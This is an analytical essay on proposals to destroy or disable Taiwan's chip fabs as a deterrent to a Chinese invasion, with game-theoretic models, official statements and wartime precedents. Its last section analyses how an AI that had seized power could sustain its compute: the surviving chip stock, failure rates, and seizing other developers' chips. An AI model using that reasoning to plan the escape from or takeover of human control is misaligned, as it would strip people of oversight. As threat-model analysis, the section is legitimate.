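### Can anyone put a price on Taiwan?

Cliff thought the proposal had a more basic problem than a small D. He argued that the material benefits of unification are almost irrelevant, because China already has nearly all of them. When he spoke in March 2022, people travelled freely across the strait and trade was almost unrestricted. China could not station troops on the island, but it had promised not to do so after a peaceful unification.

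The remaining value is symbolic. The leader who brought Taiwan back could expect to be remembered as a national hero, and no outsider can calculate how much he would sacrifice for that. Cliff's description of trade became less accurate seven months later, when the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, but that changes S rather than V.

V is unknown, but with the other numbers unchanged, the threat changes Beijing's decision only if V is between about 69 and 90. Beijing holds back without any threat if V is lower, and invades even if the threat is certain to be carried out if V is higher. If V were 200, invading would still have a payoff of 72 without the plants. Better defences could deter Beijing even then, but only by pushing p below about 26%. This fits Cliff's own preference for deterrence by denial, since even a leader who would accept almost any loss to take Taiwan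 has little reason to start a war he expects to lose.

Cliff's other objection is that a country does not decide as one person would. He cited the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that groups cannot always combine their members' preferences into a consistent ranking. Suppose three factions in Beijing are choosing between invading, blockading and waiting:

- **Hawks** prefer an invasion, then a blockade, then waiting.
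- **Gradualists** prefer a blockade, then waiting, then an invasion.
- **Doubters** prefer waiting, but if China must act, they prefer a quick invasion to a long blockade.

Two out of three factions prefer an invasion to a blockade, two prefer a blockade to waiting, and two prefer waiting to an invasion. The decision depends on the order in which they consider the options, and a threat that makes one option less attractive may not change the decision.

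The problem Arrow's theorem describes disappears, though, if one person always decides, and Xi has concentrated so much power that China may be closer to this exception than most countries. Cliff's argument about motives is harder to answer. He says that China's leaders have repeatedly put their hold on power before the good of the nation. If so, V and D should measure the effects on Xi's position rather than on China's economy. A chip shortage that closed factories might threaten him if people blamed him, but help him if they blamed the Americans.

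He also thinks the leaders would accept almost any damage to prevent the permanent loss of Taiwan, because the party could remove them for failing. In the model, a Taiwanese declaration of independence would raise R. If R rose above 12, Beijing would invade even if it were certain to lose the plants. McKinney and Harris therefore want to combine their threats with reassurance about independence. Chan and Cliff reply that the United States already offers those assurances.

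"Broken Nest" had answered part of this criticism four months before Cliff made it. McKinney and Harris pointed out that if China's leaders did not weigh gains against losses, denial would fail as well as punishment. They added that China has tolerated the status quo for decades, although its military strategists call Taiwan a core interest with no room for manoeuvre. This is a good answer to the claim that no threatened loss could restrain Beijing, but Cliff says only that outsiders cannot measure how much Beijing would be willing to lose. He accepts that anything that adds to China's losses from an invasion helps to deter one, and concludes that relying on punishment alone would be foolish.

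### What people in China have said about the plants

Chinese statements give some idea of S, although most are meant to persuade. The Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's relations with the island, mostly accuses Taipei of misusing the industry. In February 2025 its spokeswoman, Zhu Fenglian, said that Taiwan's ruling party was using chips "to seek independence" and giving companies away as "souvenirs" (Fortune, 2025). She claimed that people in Taiwan feared TSMC would become the "United States Semiconductor Manufacturing Co."

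Asked that October about TSMC's difficulties in the United States, she called for the two sides to cooperate on AI and other advanced technology (Xinhua's *Mainland spokesperson calls for cross-Strait joint efforts to resist external challenges* (2025)). Another spokesman, Chen Binhua, said unification would bring the two sides' supply chains closer and open a market of 1.4 billion people to Taiwan. According to Taiwan News, Taiwan's government replied that such material benefits hold little appeal for its people.

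These remarks show that Beijing values the chip industry and dislikes seeing it move to America. But a government that wanted Taiwan for historical reasons would say the same things, so the remarks don't show that Beijing would invade to get the industry.

The economist Chen Wenling wanted China to seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. The Japan Times (2022) reported that she presented the seizure as part of rebuilding China's supply chains. The Chinese news site Guancha published a version of her argument under a title saying that China could not let TSMC move to the United States. eeNews Europe suggested that her argument could be a warning to Washington and a response to the American proposal to destroy the plants.

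The important detail in Chen's scenario is that the sanctions come before the invasion. China would already have incurred that part of C and could no longer avoid it by not invading. The resulting chip shortage would also make the plants more valuable to capture. Sanctions therefore deter an invasion best before they are imposed. This supports McKinney and Harris's argument that export controls have made an invasion more attractive, though we can't infer from one economist's speech that Xi reasons the same way.

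In August 2026 Hupan Kanju (湖畔看局), an unofficial Beijing social media account on Taiwan affairs, discussed what should happen to TSMC after unification. According to 愛傳媒's summary, the commentary said China should guarantee that political change would not harm TSMC's ability to run its business independently or develop technology. It also called for China to connect the company to the mainland's enormous market and make sure that smaller firms and ordinary families in Taiwan share the gains.

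The commentary attributes the industry's strength to long research and international cooperation. It therefore assumes that the plants survive and that foreign partners keep working with them. The broken nest proposal and an allied embargo would prevent this. If officials share the commentary's view, they probably value a working TSMC more than captured machines, and S would be small after a violent conquest but much larger after a peaceful unification.

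The Communist Party has also condemned McKinney and Harris's proposal in writing. McKinney and Harris told their Taiwanese critics that this was unsurprising, because the party would rather have Taiwan depend on American protection, which the party might hope to prevent. But the party had a simpler reason to condemn the proposal, because it made the Americans look willing to ruin Taiwan. The condemnation is therefore weak evidence that the threat worried Xi.

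### Who would lose more?

So far, the model includes only China's own gains and losses. A government may also care about its rival's losses, and may accept harm to itself if the rival suffers more.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect a country's power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has, because AI systems could do much of the work that people do now, and the number of chips limits how many systems can run at once.

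The West has far more AI chips than China but depends on Taiwan for most of them, while export controls already deny China many of the best chips. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, China also spends as much on its own plants each year as the entire American subsidy programme of 2022. They warn that an invasion could reverse the West's lead and allow China to become the world's dominant power. They propose building plants for AI chips at home rather than threatening the ones in Taiwan.

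In the model, McKinney and Harris's "silicon magnet" argument implies that export controls lower D and raise S. Suppose D falls from 8 to 2 and S rises from 10 to 20. Without a threat, the payoff from invading is 10 (0.7 × 100 − 60). If the threat is certain to be carried out, the payoff is −6, and Beijing still holds back. But Beijing must now think the threat is at least 94% likely to be carried out, whereas anything above 53% was enough before the change.

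The threat is a weaker deterrent if Beijing counts its rivals' losses as gains for itself. Suppose that losing the plants would cost the United States and its allies 20 points, and that Beijing counts each point they lose as a gain of w points. With the original numbers, Beijing's payoff from invading when it is certain to lose the plants becomes −12 + 20w. If w is 0.25, the payoff is −7 and Beijing holds back. If w is 0.5, it is −2 and Beijing invades. If w is 1, it is 8, which is higher than the 3 that Beijing could expect without a threat, so threatening to destroy the plants would encourage an invasion.

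McKinsey's figures suggest that China would lose 16% of its total output and the United States 11%. This is consistent with Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, because they are concerned with AI, while McKinsey counted every kind of chip. A Chinese leader who thought mainly about factories and jobs would see China losing, both absolutely and relative to the United States, but one who believed that advanced AI would soon decide which country dominated the world might see a relative gain.

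The West would keep the chips already in its data centres, so it is also uncertain how quickly China could catch up. Suppose the West has 100 units of AI chips and China has 10. After Taiwan's plants close, the West gets 10 new units a year from plants elsewhere. If China makes five a year, after five years it will have 35 and the West will have 150. If China instead starts at five and doubles its output every year, it will have 165 by then, more than the West.

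These numbers are invented too, and they leave out chips that fail. Doubling output for five years would be remarkable for an industry that still lacks EUV machines, especially if a war cut off its Japanese chemicals and Dutch servicing. The West would also be building replacement plants, and its other plants would probably give priority to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have good reason to say that the West would lose more of its future supply. But for China to gain the decisive advantage they warn about, its own production would have to grow much faster than it has so far.

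### Could China attack the plants itself?

If destroying the plants would hurt the West's AI companies more than China's, Beijing might consider destroying them itself, without waiting for Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a government that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power may decide to act before it is too late, though their examples are cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. They recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

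"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that the great powers will deter one another from seeking a monopoly on advanced AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Taiwan's chip plants have some advantages as a target for Beijing, because a few sites make most of the world's AI chips and are within easy reach of Chinese missiles. Attacking them would also be a less direct strike on the United States than bombing data centres in Texas or Virginia, since Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory.

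But attacking the plants would work slowly. An American company close to a breakthrough would already have the chips it needed for its next system. To stop it, China would have to destroy the plants years in advance, when it had the least evidence that the danger was real. Sabotaging the data centres or the project itself would work much faster.

Attacking the plants to cause the delay would also hurt China badly. It would lose Taiwan's older chips, which its factories still buy, and any hope of taking over a working TSMC. Many fabs are in or near cities, so missiles would kill people whom Beijing calls its compatriots, and the attack would probably start the war that China had hoped to win quickly. There is no public evidence that Beijing is planning such a strike.

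The AI race could still make a war more likely by raising R. If Chinese leaders believed that waiting would leave them permanently behind, R might rise from 5 to 15. They would then invade even if they were certain to lose the plants, because invading (−12) would be better than waiting (−15). They would not need to want the plants or enjoy the West's losses.

A blockade would suit such leaders better than a missile attack. Taiwan stores so little natural gas that China could shut down much of the island's industry within weeks by stopping fuel ships. The flow of new AI chips would stop while the plants stayed largely intact, and China could offer to lift the blockade in return for concessions, including an end to export controls. McKinney and Harris's mechanism would not go off, because a confirmed invasion is what triggers it. If Taiwan disabled its plants during a blockade, it would only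 prolong the West's shortage of AI chips.

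## Would the threat be believed?

A threat to disable the plants can deter Beijing only if Beijing expects someone to carry it out. Taiwan would have to disable them after an invasion had begun, when doing so could no longer prevent it. Patrick Mendis and Hon-Min Yau made this objection to the broken nest proposal in The National Interest.

### After the landing

Economists call this a commitment problem, in which someone would benefit from promising to do something later but will have no reason to do it when the time comes. Suppose, for illustration, that Taiwan's leaders value peace at 100, an occupation with working plants at 20 and an occupation with ruined plants at 10. They want Beijing to believe that it would capture ruined plants, because that might preserve the peace. But once Chinese troops are ashore, the leaders can only choose between 20 and 10, and they would do better to keep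 the plants working, since the plants would still provide wages and give Taiwan something to bargain with. Beijing can work this out beforehand and ignore the threat.

The choice is harder still if Taiwan might win. If its army has a 30% chance of driving the invaders out, demolishing the plants on the first day has a 30% chance of being needless. But if the government waits until defeat is certain, Chinese troops may already be inside the plants.

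Some people might prefer to ruin the plants even then. A president who expected exile or prison might care more about keeping the plants from China than about wages under occupation. But the president would need engineers to do the work, most of whom would have to live under the occupiers afterwards. China could announce in advance that it would punish anyone who damaged a machine.

McKinney and Harris concede that making the threat credible is hard, though perhaps easier than persuading Beijing that the United States would risk a great-power war. They also note that, paradoxically, Taiwan would never have to carry out a threat that China fully believed.

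### Removing the choice

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, observed in the 1950s that people can sometimes strengthen a threat by giving up their freedom to back down. McKinney and Harris's automatic mechanism applies this idea. If sensors or a computer set off the demolition, it would not depend on what Taiwan's leaders preferred after a landing.

The obvious danger of an automatic mechanism is a false alarm. In January 2024, four days before Taiwan's presidential election, the defence ministry sent an emergency alert to phones across the island because a Chinese rocket was carrying a satellite overhead. The English version mistakenly warned of a missile, and the ministry apologised. The mechanism would also have to distinguish an invasion from the large military exercises China regularly holds around Taiwan.

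If the mechanism had a 1% chance of going off by mistake each year, the chance of at least one accident in ten years would be nearly 10%. That risk might still be worth accepting. If Taiwan regarded an invasion as ten times as bad as losing the fabs, the mechanism would only need to lower the yearly chance of invasion by 0.1 percentage points to offset the risk of accidents. But nobody could measure such a small effect, and an accidental demolition might look like the start of a war.

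Taiwan could require two independent signals before the mechanism went off. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of two false alarms at once would be one in 10,000. But requiring a second signal would also give China another way to stop the demolition. If Chinese jamming or missiles had a 10% chance of blocking each signal in a real invasion, the mechanism would work 81% of the time, compared with 90% if it needed only one signal.

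The Soviet Union tried a compromise in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, which was meant to ensure nuclear retaliation if an American attack killed the leadership. Soviet leaders had to switch it on during a crisis, and officers in a bunker would still decide whether to launch. A similar arrangement in Taiwan would greatly reduce the risk of a peacetime accident, but it would bring back part of the commitment problem, because the president could decline to switch it on or the officers could refuse to act.

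China might also sabotage the mechanism before invading, or seize the plants by surprise. The people who installed and maintained the mechanism would know where it was and how it worked, and Beijing would try to recruit them. TSMC already has trouble keeping secrets. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors detained current and former employees on suspicion of stealing information about its 2-nanometre process. If Beijing secretly disabled the mechanism, Taiwan would keep relying on a threat that no longer deterred Beijing.

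### Pledges and delegation

A public pledge never to give up the plants would be safer than explosives. To support this idea, McKinney and Harris cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that leaders lose support at home when they back down from a public threat, which gives them a reason to follow through. In the earlier example, the pledge would work if Taiwan's leaders lost more than 10 points by breaking it.

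It is hard to see who would punish Taiwan's leaders heavily for failing to carry out the threat. An occupation would end free elections, and many voters would presumably be relieved that the plants had survived. Taiwan's presidents are also limited to two four-year terms, and a successor from a party that favours better relations with Beijing could withdraw the threat.

Another option is to give the decision to someone who would lose less by carrying it out. ASML can reportedly disable its machines remotely, so the decision could rest with the company and the Dutch government, which do not depend on TSMC's wages. But China can put pressure on them too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and after about seven weeks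 the Dutch suspended the order that had given them control. The Dutch might hold out longer if China had invaded Taiwan, but China would have much more at stake and would probably retaliate more severely.

The United States could also make the threat. It has the weapons to destroy the plants and a strong interest in keeping them from China, but it also needs their chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that losing Taiwan's output would be an "economic apocalypse", according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026). Beijing might doubt that Washington would deliberately cause one. It would have less reason for doubt if China had already captured the plants and stopped exports, because the United States would then lose little by destroying them.

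Delegation also means Taiwan loses control of the decision. American leaders might attack the plants while Taiwan still hoped to win or was negotiating a ceasefire. They might also hold back after Taiwan asked them to attack, because they hoped to recapture the plants.

Schelling described another possibility, "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that is unwilling to do something terrible deliberately can still deter an enemy by creating a risk that nobody fully controls. Taiwan already benefits from such a risk, because Beijing can't know whether fighting would damage the fabs, whether the engineers would cooperate or how long suppliers would stay away. Taiwan can add to the uncertainty by making quiet preparations and refusing to discuss them. This is cheaper and safer than an automatic mechanism, but Beijing can still hope that the fabs would keep running.

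### Crises without an invasion

A blockade is only one of several ways in which China could put pressure on Taiwan without setting off any of these arrangements.

Beijing knows that any Taiwanese government would be unlikely to destroy TSMC if China only inspected ships at sea or seized Kinmen, a group of small islands that Taiwan governs a few kilometres off the Chinese coast. In a quarantine, Chinese coastguard ships would stop and inspect vessels bound for Taiwan, and Beijing could call this ordinary customs enforcement. A blockade would go further and stop most traffic by force. American officials have told chip executives that a blockade alone could cut off Taiwan's exports, Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*.

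China could increase the pressure in small steps, none of which would justify disabling the chip plants. A threat to disable them at an early step would be hard to believe. If Taiwan threatened to do so only after a landing near Hsinchu, China could do a great deal of harm without triggering the threat.

Pham and Scholten think that dependence on foreign suppliers can help in these cases, as long as governments make clear which Chinese actions would bring retaliation and which reversals they would reward. If China imposed a quarantine, suppliers could stop servicing some machines in mainland China. They could do more if the quarantine became a blockade, and resume service when the ships went home. Each step would be small enough to be believable. Demolition can't work this way, because Taiwan can only do it once and would have nothing to offer China afterwards.

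The threat would be hardest to believe in a negotiated surrender. Suppose months of blockade had exhausted Taiwan's fuel and the government agreed to talks. Working fabs would be among the most valuable things it had to offer, and Beijing would probably insist on receiving them intact, with their staff. Taiwan might then use the threat to destroy them to bargain for better terms, such as more self-government, but only by agreeing to hand them over in return.

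To carry out the threat after such a deal, Washington would have to attack an island whose own government had just made peace. Suppliers could still refuse to service the plants, but they would have less reason to keep refusing for years if many Taiwanese had accepted the settlement and wanted their jobs back.

### Who has spoken for it?

No government has publicly adopted the threat. According to Taiwan News, Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that an unnamed American official had described a White House contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants in the worst case. Even if this was accurate, a secret plan could not deter Beijing from invading, though it could keep the plants from China afterward.

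Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, denied the report when legislators asked him about it five days later. He said the Americans had no need to destroy the plants, because without foreign machines and parts "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg". The defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said Taiwan's war games had not included an evacuation of TSMC's engineers. Chen's argument doesn't require Taiwan to threaten itself, but it depends on a cutoff lasting, which Harris doubts.

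The strongest statements have come from Americans who were out of office or were describing other people's ideas. Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, said in a March 2023 interview that the United States would not let China have the plants. Asked whether they would really be gone, he answered, "I can't imagine they'd be intact," but did not say that a plan existed (Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023)). He had also told a summit of the Richard Nixon Foundation that he did not think "we would ever allow" China to take the factories intact (Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*).

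He soon backed away from this. Eight days after the interview was published, President Tsai Ing-wen decorated him in Taipei (Taiwan's Presidential Office, *President Tsai confers decoration on former White House National Security Advisor*, 2023). At a press conference that Friday, he said that only China threatened Taiwan and that the industry would not survive a war (FTV News, *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan*, 2023). 愛傳媒 counts three such clarifications. With these, his threat became a prediction, much like that of TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who expects war to destroy everything. Such a prediction may discourage an invader, but it doesn't commit anyone to act.

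At a conference in May 2023, the host asked Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, how American chip policy could deter China. Moulton mentioned a threat to blow up TSMC as one of the "interesting ideas" that people had suggested, but added that it was not necessarily the best strategy and that the Taiwanese really disliked it. When Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, called it a terrible idea, he said twice that he was not promoting it, and added that American policymakers were actively debating such options. He also argued that the United States might suffer just as much if China captured the plants (Taipei Times).

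Elbridge Colby, best known for a 2021 book that urges the United States to defend Taiwan by making an invasion fail, was much more direct. In May 2023 he wrote on Twitter that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched", according to Datacenter Dynamics. In February 2024 he called disabling or destroying the company "table stakes", meaning the minimum to expect, if China was taking over Taiwan. He added that the Taiwanese should realise it would be the least of their problems (Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan*). Colby was a private citizen when he wrote both posts.

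Colby is now the US under secretary of defence for policy. At his confirmation hearing in March 2025, he promised to give the president military options for "deterring and, if necessary, denying an attack on Taiwan" at a reasonable cost to Americans, the Taipei Times reported. He repeated his view that Taiwan is not essential to America's survival. It is unclear whether he still favours destroying the plants. A year later, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, criticised the new National Defense Strategy, which Colby had helped to write, for not mentioning Taiwan (Breaking Defense, 2026). Beijing may suspect that Colby would recommend an attack on the plants, but the United States has not committed to one.

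Taiwan's government has opposed an American attack on the plants. After Moulton's remark, Chiu said that Taiwan's armed forces were responsible for protecting the island's people and strategic resources and would not tolerate anyone bombing its facilities (Taiwan News). If Chiu meant this literally, American pilots might face Taiwanese air defences as well as Chinese ones. He was probably trying to reassure the public, but his answer also showed Beijing that Taiwan and the United States had not agreed on a plan.

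### Harm in peacetime

David Sacks argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that merely discussing the threat helps China. Beijing wants Taiwanese people to conclude that the United States is unreliable and they should settle on China's terms. In February 2023 Chinese state media began publicising an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, referred to it the next month.

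O'Brien's comments came at a good time for this campaign. *US 'chip war' puts Taiwan's semiconductor sector in tough position* (2023), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, used them as evidence that American elites were becoming hysterical. After Tsai decorated O'Brien, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of selling the island away.

Moulton's remark spread in a similar way. A Chinese television channel posted a clip of it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. FTV News' *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023) reports that the clip included his comment that the idea was not necessarily the best strategy, but left out his statement that he didn't advocate it. Taiwan's premier and foreign minister blamed Chinese cognitive warfare, their term for propaganda meant to change how people think. Volunteers at Cofacts,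 a Taiwanese fact-checking site, explained that members of Congress were discussing the idea but had reached no conclusion.

Hioe (2025) reports that Colby's posts caused alarm in Taiwan without any misleading editing, because he had recommended what people accused him of recommending, so Beijing had not manufactured all of the anger.

It is harder to show that any of this changed public opinion. In surveys by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, the share of Taiwanese who considered the United States trustworthy fell from about 45% in 2021 to 34% in 2023. The talk of destroying TSMC may have contributed, but so may two other developments in the same period. American troops stayed out of the war after Russia invaded Ukraine, and many Taiwanese came to resent American pressure to move chip production abroad.

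In more recent surveys, Wen-Chin Wu, also of Academia Sinica, found that people in Taiwan rely on American protection but doubt it would come. Their willingness to fight varied with age and how the interviewer phrased the question. Debates over TSMC's investments had also become closely linked to how people thought about national defence (APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*). If people already connect TSMC with the island's safety, a plan to destroy it could plausibly weaken their will to resist, as Sacks fears. Pollsters do not appear to have asked them directly, in any major poll, whether they would accept such a plan.

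McKinney and Harris reply that refusing to consider economic self-harm would show Beijing "a dangerous unwillingness to take risks in pursuit of self-defense". They have a point, since a government that will sacrifice nothing is unlikely to fight for long. But a determined government might refuse to wreck its main industry because it expected to win and would need the money. Taiwan can show its determination in other ways. It extended conscription from four months to a year in 2024 and has raised its defence spending, and both would still be useful if China invaded.

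Mendis and Yau add that a deterrent normally threatens the enemy's forces or cities, whereas this one would threaten Taiwan's own property. That objection is too simple, because China would also lose chips and perhaps a valuable prize. But it helps explain why it is so hard to win the Taiwanese public's support for the threat.

Investors could leave as well. Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway bought about $4 billion of TSMC shares in 2022 and sold most of them within three months. Buffett said in May 2023 that TSMC was a marvellous company but he didn't like its location. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Taiwan's government was trying to calm talk of war at the time, and linked Buffett's comments with Moulton's. But Buffett did not mention a threat to destroy the plants, and the danger of war would have been reason enough to sell.

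Other investors disagree. TSMC's shares cost about NT$2,400 in August 2026, nearly five times their price when Buffett spoke. So talk has done little visible damage, but real preparations could do more. Foreign investors own most of TSMC, and Taiwan's government owns only about 6%. If the government installed explosives in the fabs, shareholders might sue, insurers might withdraw, and customers such as Nvidia might demand that TSMC make more of their chips in Arizona. Removing TSMC's records and preparing to lock its machines would alarm these groups less.

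### Sweden's mines and Switzerland's tunnels

McKinney and Harris give one sentence to their precedent, Sweden's wartime threat to wreck its iron mines. They cite a 1960 article by Gunnar Hägglöf, a Swedish diplomat who had negotiated wartime trade with Berlin, but do not discuss what Sweden had prepared or what Germany knew about it.

Germany needed the ore. It imported about 10 million tonnes from Sweden in 1939, roughly half of its iron ore imports, and much of this came from Kiruna and Malmberget in the far north. Sweden seems to have prepared demolitions there and let the Germans know, although it is uncertain how thorough the preparations were. The Swedes could have wrecked the mining equipment, the harbour at Luleå, and the railway and its electricity supply, but they could not have destroyed the ore itself, and Germany could eventually have repaired the rest.

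Other reasons explain Germany's restraint at least as well. Sweden kept shipping the ore, so Germany had little to gain by invading. Securing that supply was one of Hitler's stated aims when he ordered the invasion of Denmark and Norway in March 1940. Once he held both countries, Sweden was largely cut off from the West, and its government made large concessions. German soldiers made about two million journeys on Swedish railways between 1940 and 1943, and in June 1941 Sweden let a German division cross its territory to Finland. Germany had also captured French iron mines in 1940, and it soon needed its troops in the Soviet Union.

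Switzerland prepared more openly. After France fell in 1940, General Henri Guisan, the Swiss commander, planned to withdraw most of the army into the Alps and fight from there. Swiss engineers built chambers for explosives into bridges, mountain roads and railway tunnels. The most important tunnels were the Gotthard and the Simplon, which carried trains between Germany and Italy. Italy had almost no coal of its own. After Britain stopped coal deliveries to Italy by sea that year, Italy depended on German coal that came over the Alps by rail.

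Guisan wanted the Germans to know about the Alpine stronghold, since it could not deter them otherwise. It is less clear how much they knew about the charges in specific tunnels. In the summer of 1940, German officers drew up plans to invade Switzerland, but Hitler never ordered an attack. As with Sweden, he could get much of what he wanted without one. Coal trains ran through Switzerland for most of the war, Swiss factories sold Germany weapons, and the Swiss National Bank bought gold from the German central bank for about 1.2 billion francs. The Swiss army and the mountains would also have made an invasion difficult even if the tunnels had survived.

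Switzerland's experience is mildly encouraging about the risk of accidents. Its army left explosives in some bridges until 2014, so a country can live with prepared demolitions for decades if soldiers have to set them off by hand. Storing large quantities of explosives was more dangerous. An underground ammunition depot at Mitholz exploded in 1947 and killed nine people.

Sweden's threat to destroy its mines and Switzerland's threat to destroy its tunnels were both easier to believe than Taiwan's would be. Swiss troops could have held the tunnels after losing most of the country, because the tunnels were inside the area they planned to defend to the end. The chip plants in Hsinchu, by contrast, could be among the first places to fall. Sweden and Switzerland would also have lost much less than Taiwan by carrying out their threats, since neither depended mainly on its mines or tunnels for its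 living.

Germany could keep using the mines and the tunnels as long as it did not attack. China gets a similar reward for leaving Taiwan's plants alone, but the greatest difference is that export controls have reduced that reward.

Germany never tested either threat, but Japan did something close to that in the Dutch East Indies. The Dutch had prepared to destroy their oil installations, but Japan badly needed the oil and invaded anyway. After taking Tarakan in January 1942, Japan sent captured Dutch officers to the oil port of Balikpapan to warn that it would kill the Dutch there if anyone damaged the installations. The Dutch destroyed them, and Japanese troops killed about 80 people in reprisal the following month. At Palembang, Japanese paratroopers landed near the two refineries and captured one largely intact. By 1943 the islands were producing about three-quarters as much oil as before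 the war.

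## Could an AI in power keep its chip supply without human workers?

Japan could restore the captured oil wells of the Dutch East Indies because it had its own drillers and engineers to send there. An AI system that seized power would have no such workforce. It would depend on people it could pay, persuade or force, and on whatever robots existed. No AI has gained lasting control over human institutions against people's will, and experts disagree about whether one ever could. One that controlled the main governments, armies and companies would still need electricity and repairs to keep running on the chips it had. To grow, it would eventually need new chips, and therefore the fabs and all their foreign machines and materials.

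### The chips already in data centres

Stopping the fabs would end the supply of new AI chips but leave the chips already in data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, measures both in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia processor that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch converts other chips by dividing the number of simple calculations each can do per second by the number an H100 can do. One of Google's seventh-generation processors counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion uses specifications on paper, and real performance can differ, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

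Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. Installing them takes time, so probably only about 12 to 16 million were running by then.

Computing capacity has kept growing, though a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that it had grown 2.6 times in a year, which would bring the total to about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Adding up shipments gives almost the same total. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, the main makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly shipments then grew at Epoch's rate of 2.5 times a year, the makers would add about 33 million in 2026, for a total of 53 million. Both totals seem to rest on the same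 sales estimates, so their agreement is a check on the arithmetic but not independent evidence.

The growth may be slowing further. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs that the rate has also fallen since 2024. These signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If all chip production stopped at the end of 2026, the AI would keep its 53 million H100-equivalents, less any that failed. Two years later, it would have about 15% of the computing power it would have had if the stock had kept growing 2.6 times a year. The loss could be larger, because new chips also have better memory and connections. By Epoch's measure, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in a year.

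A single AI could still gain computing power for a while after the fabs stopped by taking over other people's chips. OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most chips together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to choosing advertisements and videos, generating images and running other companies' models. An AI that started with OpenAI's share could increase its computing power seven- to tenfold by seizing everything else. It could also improve its software so that each copy needed fewer chips, though those gains would run out too.

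Most of this stock is far from Taiwan. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China. The supply of new chips is much more exposed to a war in Taiwan, because four TSMC customers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) accounted for about 97% of the shipments that Voronoi counted. Huawei, which American rules bar from using TSMC, supplied the other 3%.

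### How long the stock would last

The best-known public record of failures comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 language models. Meta ran 16,384 H100 processors together and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty processors caused 148 of them, and faults in the processors' attached memory caused 72. Together, these 220 faults amount to a yearly rate of about 9 per 100 processors (220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09).

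The table assumes that every fault is permanent, that nobody replaces anything and that chips fail at a constant rate. It also includes a lower and a higher rate for comparison.

| Chips lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half are gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 13 to 14 years |
| 9% | 91% | 62% | 39% | About 7 years |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | About 3 years |

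If a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents lost 9% of its chips a year, about 33 million would remain after five years, well above the 20 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Because the stock has grown so quickly, even a loss of 20% a year would leave about 17 million, slightly more than were probably running at the end of 2025.

Meta's figure probably overstates permanent failures, because Meta counted interruptions rather than dead chips, and some faulty processors work again after a reset. But 54 days is too short to show how chips age. Newer hardware is not clearly more reliable. In 2025, researchers who analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, reported that memory errors were about three times as frequent on H100s as on the previous generation. Other critical parts of the H100 were more reliable.

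The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which ran 18,688 older Nvidia processors for nearly seven years. In 2020, George Ostrouchov and colleagues found that the processors' reliability depended heavily on how well the machine cooled them. Titan also needed three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly around the processors and one on their circuit boards. Its history suggests that such chips can last for many years, but also that a single bad component can threaten thousands of them at once, which a constant failure rate doesn't account for.

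People in the industry disagree about how long a heavily used AI chip lasts. In 2024 an unnamed Google engineer quoted in the technology press expected one to three years. Cloud companies usually spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, based on a guess about its useful life. Epoch says only that AI hardware generally lasts for several years. Chips sold in the last two years provide most of the existing stock's computing power. Their young age would help an AI at first, but if chips wear out at a certain age, a large share would do so at about the same time.

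### Repairs and electricity

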